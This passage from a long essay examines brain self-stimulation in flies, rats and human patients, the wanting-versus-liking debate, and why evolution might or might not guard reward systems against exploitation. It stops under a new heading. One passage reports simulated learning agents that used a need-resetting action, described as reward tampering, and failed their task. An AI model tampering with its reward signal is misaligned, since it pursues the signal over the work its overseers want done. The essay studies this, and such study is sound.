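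The same activation made starved flies less likely to approach sugar, as if they had already eaten. This resembles the false satiety that Spies proposed for rats, though Rossi and Stutz found no sign of it in their rats. Flies and rats may therefore neglect food for different reasons. The rats may still be hungry but prefer the stimulation, while the flies may partly lose interest in food.

The fly experiments also show how bodily need normally regulates these neurons. Jovanoski and colleagues recorded from them while flies drank sugar solution or water. Starvation increased the response to sugar in both the β′2 and γ4 neurons, and dehydration increased the response of the γ4 neurons to water. Light activates the neurons whatever the fly's condition, and it created shock-resistant memories even in flies that had eaten their fill. As in Conover and Shizgal's account of electrical reward in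 rats, the artificial signal enters after the stage at which need adjusts the natural one.

These results do not show that a fly would starve itself to get the stimulation. Each food test lasted only two minutes, and the flies were following an odour, not operating a switch. In an experiment closer to those on rats, a fly could turn on the light by entering one part of its chamber, food would be available in another part, and researchers would track the fly's weight and survival for several days.

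### How widespread the weakness may be

The last common ancestor of flies and mice lived more than 500 million years ago. *A Fly's Eye View of Natural and Drug Reward* (Lowenstein and Velazquez-Ulloa, 2018) describes the chemistry and circuitry of reward as partly conserved since then, with dopamine central in both groups. Vulnerability to self-stimulation is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to rodents. It may be as old as the dopamine system if that ancestor already learned through dopamine, or it arose twice if the two lineages developed their reward systems separately.

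This weakness may come with learning from a reward signal, since anything that raises the signal directly can reinforce a behaviour without benefiting the animal. If so, other animals that learn this way should have some form of it too, including many that nobody has fitted with an electrode or an optical fibre.

It is harder to predict how much food, water or safety such an animal would give up. In flies, the amount depended on activating enough neurons of the right kinds together, and in mice it also depended on connections outside the dopamine system. The same basic weakness could therefore do much more harm to one species than to a distantly related one.

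## Reports from human patients, and whether stimulation is pleasant

Unlike rats, mice and flies, a few people who controlled the current in their own brains could describe how it felt. Some reported pleasure. But one man kept pressing his lever after the current was off, and a woman who stimulated herself all day sometimes begged for limits on her access to the device. These people were also ill, so generalising from them is risky.

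### The Tulane patients

Many of the early reports come from Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) describes research that began in 1950, lasted three decades and involved about 100 patients. Heath believed that schizophrenia was a disorder of emotion, so he stimulated brain areas he thought were involved in emotion, including the septal area. According to *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*, the patients felt pleasure but the stimulation worked poorly as a treatment. The team had little experience of implanting electrodes, and complications such as infections and seizures were common at first.

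In 1963, Bishop, Elder and Heath reported in *Science* on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. In their earliest tests, he pressed a single lever at a steady rate to receive current at various sites. When the experimenters turned the current off, he kept pressing at the same rate, as many as 2,000 times, until they told him to stop. In one test, they brought in an attractive tray of food when he had not eaten for seven hours. He glanced at it repeatedly but kept pressing, even after they turned the current off. When they told him to stop, he ate heartily.

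The current evidently did not cause this apparent self-deprivation, because the man ignored the tray just as firmly without the current. Olds's first rat, by contrast, soon gave up when the lever stopped working. The man may have thought that the experimenters wanted him to continue, which would explain why he stopped as soon as they told him to. He later indicated that he knew he could have stopped to eat, but he may still have wanted to please his doctors.

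*When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) describes tests in which the same man had both a lever and a button, and the experimenters changed which electrode each one activated. This design is better because a man who only wanted to please would have no reason to follow the rewarding current from one control to the other. Koivuniemi and Otto conclude that the stimulation clearly influenced his behaviour.

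In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath concluded from two patients that people will stimulate parts of their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Relief from an illness could be one. The brain researcher José Delgado, in HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, describes a man with narcolepsy, a disorder that causes overwhelming sleepiness. For 17 weeks he had a small stimulator that counted his presses, and he used one septal button the most. He said that it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he had a reason to press it whether or not he enjoyed the feeling.

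Heath's best-known patient, whom he called B-19, was a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and suicidal depression. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) reports that septal stimulation brought him pleasure, euphoria, relaxation and confidence. *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, an opinion article from Scientific American's former blog network, quotes Heath's figures for the periods when B-19 controlled the current. He once stimulated his septal area 1,200 times in three hours, or about once every nine seconds, and he protested each time someone took the device away. His protests are better evidence of wanting the current than the other man's pressing, since nobody had asked him to protest.

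### Consent and the reliability of the reports

Moan and Heath wanted to make B-19, who was gay, respond sexually to women. Heath hired a prostitute and stimulated B-19's septal area while B-19 had sex with her. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, so he probably didn't feel free to refuse.

Koivuniemi and Otto define mind control as intentionally changing a person's behaviour by stimulating their brain without their consent. They argue that the 1963 experiment meets this definition. The experimenters expected the current to control the man's behaviour, as it had controlled animals' behaviour, and never reported that he had consented or understood the experiment's purpose.

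Heath's biographer, Lone Frank, thinks his critics judge him by the standards of a later time, according to History News Network's *Was a Tulane Psychiatrist Described by Some as a Monster a Victim of Presentism?* This defence is incomplete, because Baumeister dates the first sharp public criticism to the early 1970s, while the research was still going on.

The ethical problems also weaken the evidence. Patients who depended on Heath for their care had a reason to tell him what he hoped to hear. Elliot Valenstein, who had let a rat stimulate itself for 20 days, accused him of working without controls and of "reading what he wanted into the data". As a simple control, Heath could have turned off the current without telling the patient, then asked again how he felt.

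### A patient who could turn up the current

Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues (1986), in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, describe a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a structure that relays sensations to the cortex. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the details of her case. Her doctors had implanted the electrode to treat chronic pain, but she soon noticed that it also produced erotic sensations. She found these strongest when she ran the stimulator continuously at 75% of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength. The bursts did not bring her to orgasm, and she had several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat, but she kept using the device.

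At the worst stage, she stimulated herself throughout the day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, but each time demanded it back after a short break. Over two years she had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself, and became almost completely inactive.

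She also often tampered with the device to get more current than it allowed. She knew that the device acted on her brain, so she was knowingly exploiting her own reward system, which none of the animal experiments has shown an animal doing.

Her pleas for limits suggest that she wanted the current and also wanted to stop. It is hard to tell why she kept using the stimulation, because it had several effects. It may have relieved her pain, which was its purpose. Portenoy and colleagues found that it also widened her pupils, raised her cortisol, a stress hormone, and made the left side of her body weak and numb. They concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. A single case can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens.

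### Modern implants

Doctors now use deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's disease and, experimentally, several psychiatric illnesses. Koivuniemi and Otto explain that specially trained neurologists adjust the current, so patients usually have less opportunity to overuse it than Portenoy's patient had. In 2005, doctors reported an exception, a man with Parkinson's disease. According to Mind Hacks, he found that switching his stimulator on and off gave him a "morphine like" sensation, and he became fond of it.

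Other patients have become euphoric when clinicians changed the settings. *Anatomical Correlates of Uncontrollable Laughter With Unilateral Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a 52-year-old man with an electrode in the subthalamic nucleus, a common target in Parkinson's disease. At about 3 volts he felt "giddiness and euphoria" and needed to laugh so badly that he couldn't talk. The feeling grew as the voltage rose to 3.5. In *Programming for Stimulation-Induced Transient Nonmotor Psychiatric Symptoms*, another patient had "inexplicable euphoria" at 2.5 volts and again at 2.2, and the clinicians settled on 1.9. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a 73-year-old man with no history of psychiatric illness, so such effects do not seem to require a previous mood disorder.

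*Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 patients, seven of whom had experienced about two days of unusually high spirits after a change of settings, usually an increase in voltage. Most of the seven enjoyed those days and wished they had lasted longer, though two found their energy and high spirits a bit too much. Wishing that a good mood would last is much weaker than giving up meals for stimulation, but these reports are evidence that stimulation can be pleasant.

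Patients can develop addictive behaviours after surgery without desiring the current itself. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* reports that some patients develop new addictive behaviours after receiving an implant, while others recover from old ones. It attributes the new cases to misplaced electrodes or to doctors not reducing the patients' dopamine drugs enough.

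Reports of single cases can mislead readers about what stimulation usually feels like, because doctors are more likely to write up a patient who laughs uncontrollably than one who feels nothing unusual. The patients' illnesses and drugs may also change how the current affects them. And the electrodes are in different places in patients and rats, so a patient's pleasure from subthalamic nucleus stimulation does not show what a rat feels when current reaches its medial forebrain bundle.

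### The dispute over pleasure centres

The first press report of Olds and Milner's discovery described a "pleasure area" in the brain, and Olds was soon using similar language. It seems natural to infer that an animal works so hard for the current because it feels good. Shizgal connects this inference with the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that pain and pleasure determine everything people do. An animal's actions reveal its feelings if Bentham was right, but they may not if something other than pain and pleasure can also make it act.

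Shizgal thinks stimulation can keep an animal pressing a lever without feeling pleasant. In his account, the brain constantly evaluates what is happening and produces a signal that makes an animal continue or stop what it is doing. This signal can steer action without awareness. It becomes pleasure or suffering only when it enters working memory, the small store of information in use at any moment, and attention controls what enters. A strong signal usually gets in, but it may go unfelt when events are predictable and the action is well practised. Both conditions could apply to a rat that has pressed the same lever thousands of times.

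Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge instead divide reward into wanting, the motivation to obtain something, and liking, the enjoyment of it. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes their view that wanting depends on large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, whereas liking depends on smaller, more fragile systems that do not need dopamine. Robinson and Berridge developed the distinction partly to explain addiction. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that they think repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive to the drug and to anything associated with it. An addict could then want a drug more and more without enjoying it more.

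Some of the evidence for this distinction comes from the expressions that rodents make when they taste something sweet, which researchers use as a sign of liking. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes small areas of the rodent forebrain where stimulation changes either these expressions or the animal's efforts to get a reward, depending on the exact spot. If an experimenter can change an animal's effort without changing its expressions, effort is not a reliable measure of liking. But the expressions are also behaviour, so they are not conclusive evidence of what the animal feels.

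A person's behaviour can also suggest enjoyment without showing whether the person wants the current. Koivuniemi and Otto quote Delgado's account of a reserved man with epilepsy. Within 30 seconds of stimulation in the caudate nucleus, the man became friendly and talked more than twice as much, and he went on to joke and sing loudly. This happened in three sessions, but not when Delgado and his colleagues stimulated other areas. The man had no lever, so nobody learned whether he would have worked for the current.

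The distinction between wanting and liking fits the narcolepsy patient and Portenoy's patient quite well. Both kept stimulating themselves towards an orgasm that did not come, and were often anxious. But they also described pleasant sensations, so neither is a clear case of wanting without liking.

The two theories differ most over strong stimulation. If Shizgal is right, a person who pays attention to the current should usually feel more pleasure as it gets stronger. In Robinson and Berridge's theory, wanting can become very strong while pleasure stays the same or fades. Researchers could test this with consenting patients who already have electrodes. They would vary the current without telling them its strength, then ask after each burst how pleasant it was and how much the patients wanted another.

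### Working for morphine that feels like nothing

The best evidence that people will work for something without noticing any pleasure comes from a drug experiment. *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts* (Lamb, Preston and colleagues, 1991) studied five volunteers who had previously injected heroin. Once each weekday, a volunteer could earn an injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times. The injection contained either a placebo or one of four doses of morphine, and each dose was available for a week.

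| Injection | Volunteers who kept working for it | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | None | Baseline for comparison |
| 3.75 mg of morphine | 4 of 5 | No difference from placebo |
| 7.5 and 15 mg | 5 of 5 | Inconsistent effects |
| 30 mg | 5 of 5 | Liked it and identified it as "dope" |

According to Shizgal, the volunteers rated low doses zero for both liking and monetary value. He takes this as evidence that a reward signal can guide action without reaching awareness. Habit is unlikely to explain why they kept pressing for these doses, because it should also have kept them pressing for the placebo.

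Berridge describes similar results in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. Cocaine addicts worked for doses too low to produce any feeling they could report, and chose them over salt water. In an experiment without drugs, thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those who saw happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink than people who saw neutral faces, and those who saw angry faces poured and drank less. Their ratings of their own mood did not change.

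A person who gives a rating of zero may still have felt something. Former heroin users may compare a small dose with the much stronger effects they remember, and might not think a faint sense of ease is worth reporting. With only five volunteers, Lamb and colleagues could also have missed a small difference from placebo.

People also seem to have only limited motivation to work for the lowest doses that they will work for at all. In *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, Heishman, Schuh and Schuster let volunteers work for either morphine or money. When the researchers raised the payment to two dollars for each set of presses, the volunteers worked less for the lowest dose that had previously kept them pressing, but they did not work less for the highest dose.

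Morphine is therefore only a partial guide to what self-stimulation feels like. The rats that gave up food and water were working for strong current, and Lamb's volunteers did enjoy the strongest dose. Shizgal expects people to consciously feel strong stimulation, and notes that Heath's patients described stimulation as pleasant at some sites that correspond to those where rats stimulate themselves.

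### What pressing reveals about an animal's welfare

An animal's hard work for something is some evidence, though not proof, that the animal enjoys it. Wanting and liking usually go together, as *Can they Feel?* points out in a discussion of patients who are aware but cannot communicate. When a hungry rat works for sugar, it probably likes the taste. The inference is weaker when the rat works for stimulation through an electrode, because the current bypasses the senses and may activate wanting without liking.

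Experimenters can at least check whether the current is unpleasant. According to Shizgal, when researchers choose the site and settings to limit aversive side effects, rats readily start a long period of stimulation and don't press a second lever that would stop it. If the experimenter interrupts the current, the rats rush to turn it back on. So they aren't tolerating an unpleasant current to get a brief reward at the start, though they might still want the current without enjoying it.

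Scientists also disagree about whether animals have feelings at all. According to Berridge, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux thinks science cannot determine whether animals feel emotions, and assumes their defensive reactions are unconscious until someone proves otherwise. Berridge replies that nobody can prove what another person feels either, so demanding proof only for animals is a double standard. He is right that certainty is too much to ask, but people can describe conflicts that their actions may hide. Someone who only saw Portenoy's patient turning the dial might have thought she was simply enjoying herself, and would not have known that she sometimes wanted to stop.

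An animal's welfare also depends on more than how it feels while the current is on. Rossi and Stutz's self-depriving rats went without food or water, which was bad for them even if they enjoyed every burst. A rat that stimulates itself for hours but eats and sleeps normally may be no worse off. To find out, researchers would have to track the rat's weight, sleep and stress hormones, and watch how it reacts when they take the lever away. Hours of distress at losing the lever would count against any pleasure the current gave it.

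## Why natural selection should act against exploitable reward

Natural selection favors animals that leave more offspring, whether or not they enjoy their lives, so it should act against reward signals that lead animals to neglect feeding and breeding. The strength of this selection depends on how often the animals' ancestors encountered ways to exploit reward, how much harm these did, and what animals lose by guarding against them.

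### The argument and its premises

In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) call whatever an animal uses to judge how its actions affect its reproductive success a "motivation system". If this system favours harmful actions, the animal will perform more of them and be less likely to pass on the genes that built the system. They also explain why part of the system must be inborn. An animal that learns needs a standard for telling which changes are improvements. If it had learned that standard too, it would have needed an earlier one to learn it by, and so on.

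The argument that selection guards against proxy exploitation needs four premises:

1. Reward systems differ between individuals, and offspring inherit some of the differences.
2. Some reward systems let their owners obtain reward without the benefit it normally indicates.
3. Animals that do this leave fewer offspring.
4. A safeguard costs fewer offspring than it saves.

If all four are true, animals with the safeguard will become more common.

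The self-stimulation experiments support some of these premises better than others. They show that animals can obtain reward without benefit, at least when an experimenter supplies the means. They offer little evidence of inherited differences in resistance, since the Geneva mice that gave up stimulation were genetically identical to those that endured shocks for it. The experimenters measured presses and body weight but did not count offspring. Rossi and Stutz's self-depriving rats would surely have left few offspring if they had carried on, but a rat that stimulates itself and still eats enough might breed almost normally.

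Safeguards other than anchoring can protect against exploits, so evidence that animals resist an exploit is not automatically evidence for anchoring. An animal might tire of any reward that repeats too often, or learn to avoid whatever leaves it weak. The skull also keeps most objects away from the neurons that produce reward, although it presumably evolved to prevent injury.

### Incentive, payoff and selection

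Anchoring removes the incentive for animals to exploit their reward systems only if every route to the reward signal passes through the point where the brain takes need into account. A well-fed rat would then get nothing from the lever and have no reason to press it. People who say that evolution protects animals from such exploitation may have this effect of anchoring in mind. Conover and Shizgal's experiments suggest that current in the lateral hypothalamus enters after the brain has taken need into account, so a full rat still has a reason to press.

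They may instead mean that anchoring limits how much reward an animal can get. If reward comes only from relieving a deficit, it stops once the deficit is gone. But a limited reward can still be attractive if it is quick and easy to get.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested such a limit in simulated agents that had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also had simulated needs, and relieving them brought a reward with a fixed ceiling. Metoyer gave some agents an extra action that reset the needs to zero. Using it is a form of reward tampering, which means acting on the reward signal or its inputs instead of on the world the signal is meant to track. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it.

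The ceiling was low enough that an ideal agent would have used the action once or twice and still gone to the goal, but the agents did not learn to do that. When Metoyer penalized them slightly for each use, they learned the task in every run of that test. Metoyer makes no claim about evolved rewards, but the experiment shows that limiting the payoff from tampering does not necessarily remove the incentive to tamper.

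The third possible meaning is that selection removes animals that exploit their reward systems. This claim is about populations and could be true even if anchoring had no effect, because exploiters might leave fewer descendants in every generation while each still found the exploit just as tempting.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. Let *p* be the chance that an animal meets an exploit during its life, and *c* the fraction of its offspring that it then loses. Let *k* be the fraction of its offspring that a safeguard costs every animal that has it, including those that never meet the exploit. If an animal with neither problem leaves one unit of offspring, an unprotected animal leaves 1 − *pc* on average, and an animal with a perfect safeguard leaves 1 − *k*. Selection favours the safeguard when

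*pc* > *k*.

| Illustrative exploit | *p* | *c* | *pc* | *k* | Does selection favour the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and harmful | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Rare and harmful | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.02 | No |
| Rare and fatal | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | No |
| Universal but nearly harmless | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | No |

In the common and harmful case, protected animals leave 0.98 units of offspring and unprotected animals leave 0.95, a difference of about 3%. If 1% of the population starts with the safeguard and offspring copy their parent, the safeguard takes about 300 generations to reach 99%.

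In the rare and harmful case, the safeguard reduces fitness by 400 times as much as it saves. With the same *c* and *k*, selection would favour it only if more than one animal in 25 met the exploit. If only one in 10,000 finds the exploit, selection will not favour this safeguard even if the exploit kills every animal that finds it.

Real safeguards are also imperfect. If a safeguard prevents only a fraction *s* of the loss, selection favours it when *spc* exceeds *k*. In the common and harmful case, selection would favour it only if it prevented more than 40% of the loss.

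The fitness loss *k* is probably the hardest of these numbers to measure. It includes losses from the tissue and energy the safeguard uses and from the opportunities it makes the animal miss. For example, a rat that distrusted every unusually strong reward would be slow to return to an unusually rich patch of food.

### Why electrodes are a poor test

Ancestral rats never encountered electrodes, so *p* was zero for electrodes. A safeguard that protected only against electrodes would have given no advantage, and selection would have acted against it if it reduced fitness at all. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect rats to resist electrical self-stimulation.

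Self-stimulation therefore neither refutes nor confirms the argument, because both those who accept it and those who think selection never protects reward systems would expect rats to press the lever.

The experiments do count against the stronger claim that evolution has given rats a general defence against any reward that brings no benefit. A rat with such a defence should have lost interest in the current as it grew hungrier, but Rossi and Stutz's eight rats did not over four days. Perhaps a general defence does more harm than good, or rats' ancestors encountered exploitable rewards too rarely for selection to favour one, or the necessary mutations never occurred.

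Researchers could test the argument better by keeping an exploit in a population's environment for many generations. For example, they could breed fruit flies whose PAM dopamine neurons respond to light, in cages with a light in one corner and food in another. In control cages, the light would come on equally often but regardless of where the flies went. If flies from the first cages came to spend less time in the lit corner than control flies, selection would probably have produced some resistance.

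Such an experiment could take far fewer than 300 generations. If every fly encountered the light and those without the safeguard lost half their offspring, a safeguard that reduced fitness by the same amount as before would spread from 1% to 99% of flies in about 14 generations. The researchers would need to check that the light still activated the neurons, because the easiest escape might be a mutation that disabled the added gene. Such a mutation would protect the flies but reveal little about how natural reward systems evolve.

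### Simulations in which reward evolves

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) let a population of simulated creatures evolve its own reward. The creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each had one small neural network that chose its moves and another that rated how good its situation was. A creature inherited both networks, but only the first changed during its life. Learning made the creature more likely to repeat moves that raised the rating and less likely to repeat moves that lowered it.

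The network that rated situations was therefore an inherited reward system. If it rated the sight of a carnivore highly, the creature would learn to approach carnivores and would probably die before it had many offspring. Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution were more successful at surviving to the end of the simulation than populations with only one of them.

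The design made a useful reward fairly easy to evolve. As Batali and Grundy point out, the rating network received the creature's health and energy as inputs, and these determined which creatures died and which reproduced, so selection only had to make the rating rise with them. The programmers, rather than selection, also made the reward depend on changes in the rating, so a creature could not collect it by sitting still in a place it rated highly.

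Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation because the original report gave few of its settings and no statistical tests. They ran each version 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps, and measured how long the population lasted. These are their results for the neural networks and for creatures that moved at random:

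| Version | Average steps before the population died out or the run ended |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075.5 |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 |
| Random networks that never changed | 905.4 |
| Random movement | 863.8 |
| Evolution only | 836.9 |

Learning and evolution together again did best, but only 6% better than learning alone. Evolution without learning did worse than moving at random, possibly because 2,000 steps gave selection too little time to improve the networks. The 6% gain may not come from a better reward, because evolution also improved the network that chose the moves. A cleaner comparison would let creatures inherit only the network that rated situations.

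Ackley and Littman also described an effect they called shielding, in which good inborn behaviour protects a poor reward system from selection. If creatures approach plants from birth, one whose reward system wrongly treats plants as bad may still eat enough to breed before it learns to avoid them. Selection therefore keeps reward accurate only as far as animals depend on it. A reward system that has become inaccurate could then mislead them when conditions change.

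Batali and Grundy removed the signals of health and energy. In one of their simulated worlds, each situation was a four-digit binary number, and each action changed one digit. An agent gained fitness when exactly two digits were 1 and lost fitness when three or four were, but no digit directly indicated the gain or loss. In some simulations, populations evolved fairly accurate motivation systems. These systems also had consistent distortions, which often made the agents behave better, for example by helping them learn important features of their world. Selection therefore does not always favour the reward that matches fitness most closely.

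### Rewards for opening boxes and exploring

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes two simulations that give clearer examples of useful rewards that do not match fitness. In one, a creature searched for food in two boxes on a grid. After it opened a box, it had to eat at the next step or the food escaped. Its fitness was the number of times it ate.

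The researchers tried 54,000 reward schemes. Under the best ones, a hungry creature got more reward for opening a box than it got at other times, although opening a box added nothing to its fitness. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of the creature's life. The creature played with the boxes during that time, so it already knew how to reach and open them when food appeared.

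Some schemes that rewarded opening boxes led creatures to keep both boxes open even more often than the best scheme did, but these creatures did not take the time to eat. They had learned to exploit a proxy through ordinary behaviour, without direct access to their reward signals. In a population where offspring inherited their parents' schemes, selection would act against these schemes.

In the other simulation, a bird looked for a worm at the ends of three corridors. It could see the worm only when it was in the same square, and after each meal a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. The researchers compared three kinds of bird over lives of 10,000 steps:

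| What guided the bird | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 1.086 |
| Random movement | 60.51 |
| Best scheme, with a small reward for eating and a larger one for actions not tried recently | 408.70 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It planned as if everything it needed to know was in view, so it expected worms where it had found them before and got stuck. A reward for unfamiliar actions kept the bird searching. Selection would strongly favour such a reward in this world, even though it is easy to exploit in principle, because a bird could collect it by wandering around a place with no worms.

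Singh and colleagues searched through reward schemes and did not simulate a population with mutation and inheritance. Their results show which rewards would bring high fitness, but not whether or how a population would evolve them. A direct test of the selection argument would add a button that raised reward but lowered fitness, and let resistance to the button evolve. Researchers could vary how often creatures encountered the button and check whether resistance spread when *pc* exceeded *k*.

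### The debate over proxy failure

John and colleagues trace the pressure to exploit proxies to competition within the brain. Possible plans and habits compete for limited attention, time and energy, and dopamine helps determine which ones win.

This competition takes place in an animal's brain during its lifetime, whereas natural selection acts on the brain over generations. John and colleagues propose that a proxy will diverge less from the goal when selection acts on the system that uses it. If they are right, selection should keep exploitation of the reward system from reducing an animal's number of offspring too much, but it need not make exploitation impossible. In an interview with the University of Bonn (2023), they said that the pressure does not necessarily make a measure useless, and that much of their work examines what limits the failure.

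Exploits should keep appearing because an animal's ancestors experienced a limited number of environments, and its descendants might face any number of new ones. Animals also look for whatever raises the proxy, so they do not meet these new conditions purely by chance. In the simple calculation, *p* therefore depends partly on the animal's own behaviour. If two species lived among the same exploits, the one that explored more would find more of them and so gain more from a safeguard.

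One of the journal's commentaries on the paper objected that words such as "goal" and "agent" are misleading when applied to everything from physiology to economics. John and colleagues had defended such language in the paper as useful and concise. The objection matters less for the selection argument, because researchers can replace the "goal" with a count of surviving offspring.

Another commentary argued that the problem goes deeper than particular weaknesses in the dopamine system, and that treating pleasure as an organism's goal is a mistake. It recommended thinking of motivation in terms of how the brain predicts rewards and prepares for future needs. This would complicate anchoring, because an animal that eats before it is hungry, expecting to need energy later, is responding to a prediction about its body. If the prediction is wrong, its reward can mislead it even if it senses its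 present state correctly.

### New exploits, useful flexibility and cheap mistakes

Evolution is too slow to keep animals safe from new exploits, though it may have protected them from old ones. In the common and harmful case, the safeguard took about 300 generations to spread, or about 7,500 years for people at 25 years a generation. The calculation also assumed that 1% of the population already had the safeguard. If it began as a single new mutation with a 3% advantage, chance would eliminate it more than nine times out of ten. Artificial sweeteners and purified drugs are much less than 7,500 years old, so selection can have done little about them.

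A more serious problem is that safeguards against exploiting reward can also restrict flexible learning. Rats can learn to press levers because their reward signals can strengthen actions that their ancestors never performed. If a rat's brain strengthened only the actions that had fed its ancestors, an experimenter could not train it to press a lever for electrical stimulation, but the rat would also struggle to learn new ways to get food. The bird that found only eating rewarding shows how harmful such a restriction can be, though its world was designed to make exploration essential. Safeguards that greatly restrict learning should therefore be rare in animals that depend on it.

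Learning can also provide some protection, for example when an animal comes to value a sweet taste less because it stays hungry afterwards. Such learning reduces the exploit's harm and so weakens selection for an inborn safeguard. Selection might then favour animals that learn quickly from bad results over those that resist the exploit from birth. But learning protects an animal only if the bad results outweigh the immediate reward, which they did not for Rossi and Stutz's rats.

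Selection also has little effect on exploits that only slightly reduce the number of offspring. If every animal in a population wasted time on an exploit and had 1% fewer offspring as a result, a safeguard that reduced offspring by 2% would not spread. Selection might hardly act against an exploit that harmed animals only after they had finished breeding and raising young, however much they suffered, so the argument does not show that selection protects their welfare.

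If the argument's defenders can use these replies to dismiss every exploit as too new, too rare or too harmless, no observation could count against the argument. To avoid this, they would have to estimate *p*, *c* and *k* before measuring how well animals resist. For example, researchers could compare populations of one species that have lived with a harmful exploit for different lengths of time. A population in which the exploit had been common and very harmful for thousands of generations should resist it better than one that had never encountered it, provided a safeguard was available that reduced fitness only slightly. If it did not, even when researchers raised both groups in the same conditions, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

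## Rewards that can mislead animals without an electrode

Sweeteners, alcohol and drugs allow a rough version of this comparison. Fruit-eating animals have consumed alcohol for millions of years, whereas saccharin and purified cocaine date only from the nineteenth century. If selection protects the reward system from being exploited, animals should cope well with the alcohol in their usual food and badly with saccharin and purified cocaine. The comparison is rough because the substances also differ in where they act, with sweeteners acting first on the tongue and alcohol and cocaine acting directly on the brain.

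### Working for a taste

In 1950 Sheffield and Roby reported that hungry rats preferred saccharin to plain water and would learn a task to get it. They called the studies "essentially sham-feeding experiments", as quoted by Valenstein and Weber in *Potentiation of Insulin Coma by Saccharin*, because the rats tasted and swallowed without getting any nourishment. The rats' preference lasted through repeated tests. Sheffield and Roby concluded that rats do not have to learn to like sweetness, since a liking based only on its having come with food should have faded.

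Their result was another problem for the theory that all reward comes from reducing a drive. Valenstein and Weber replied that saccharin might still affect the body. They injected rats with insulin, which lowers blood sugar, and let them drink saccharin, water or glucose. In nine tests, significantly more rats died in the saccharin groups than in the water groups, while glucose protected the rats that drank it. One possible reason for the additional deaths is that the sweet taste makes rats release their own insulin. *Conditioned Hypoglycemia*, a thesis from McMaster University, reports that saccharin alone lowered rats' blood sugar, and that this response disappeared after long access to saccharin but not after long access to glucose. The rats' bodies apparently prepared for sugar when they tasted saccharin, then stopped after repeatedly receiving none.

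Hunger can make the exploit worse. Valenstein found in 1967 that well-fed rats preferred a 3% glucose solution to saccharin, but preferred saccharin during 30 days on restricted food. He noted that this does not always happen, but that when it does, rats may starve unnecessarily, which comes close to self-deprivation without an electrode. If hunger makes every sweet taste more rewarding, it increases the appeal of the sweeter drink most, and that drink can be saccharin when the glucose is weak.

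### A second check in the gut

Animals also learn from what happens after they swallow. Sclafani (2016), in *Ingestive Classics*, credits Holman with the first report of this kind, in 1968. Holman let hungry rats drink flavoured saccharin for five minutes, then pumped liquid food into their stomachs. The rats came to prefer that flavour, although the food had never touched their tongues.

*Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling* (de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues, 2008) reports that mice lacking a protein necessary for tasting sweetness still came to prefer sugar solution. According to Scientific American's *Sensing Sweets Without Taste*, this took about ten minutes, and the mice never came to prefer sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener. Sugar also made the mice release dopamine in the ventral striatum, the part of the forebrain that contains the nucleus accumbens, so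 something other than taste was activating the reward system.

In 2020 Tan and colleagues gave normal mice two bottles for 48 hours, one with glucose and one with the sweetener acesulfame K. *Learning of food preferences*, a review, reports that the mice drank similar amounts from both at first but strongly preferred glucose by the end. The difference arises in the intestine, where sensor cells detect glucose using SGLT1, a protein that carries glucose into cells. These sensor cells excite the vagus nerve, which runs from the gut to the brainstem. The sweetener does not activate this pathway. *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication* (2025), by Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues, reports that glucose in a mouse's intestine immediately activated the frontal cortex through the vagus nerve and dopamine. So the gut's signal can be fast, even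 though a mouse may need a day or two to learn which bottle produces it.

The pathway also involves the hypothalamus. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes sweet-blind mice that received sugar on one side of a chamber and sucralose on the other. Two groups of ordinary sweet-blind mice later showed preferences of 70% and 79% for the sugar side. Mice without melanin concentrating hormone neurons showed a preference of 50%, or no preference.

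### How far the check corrects the cue

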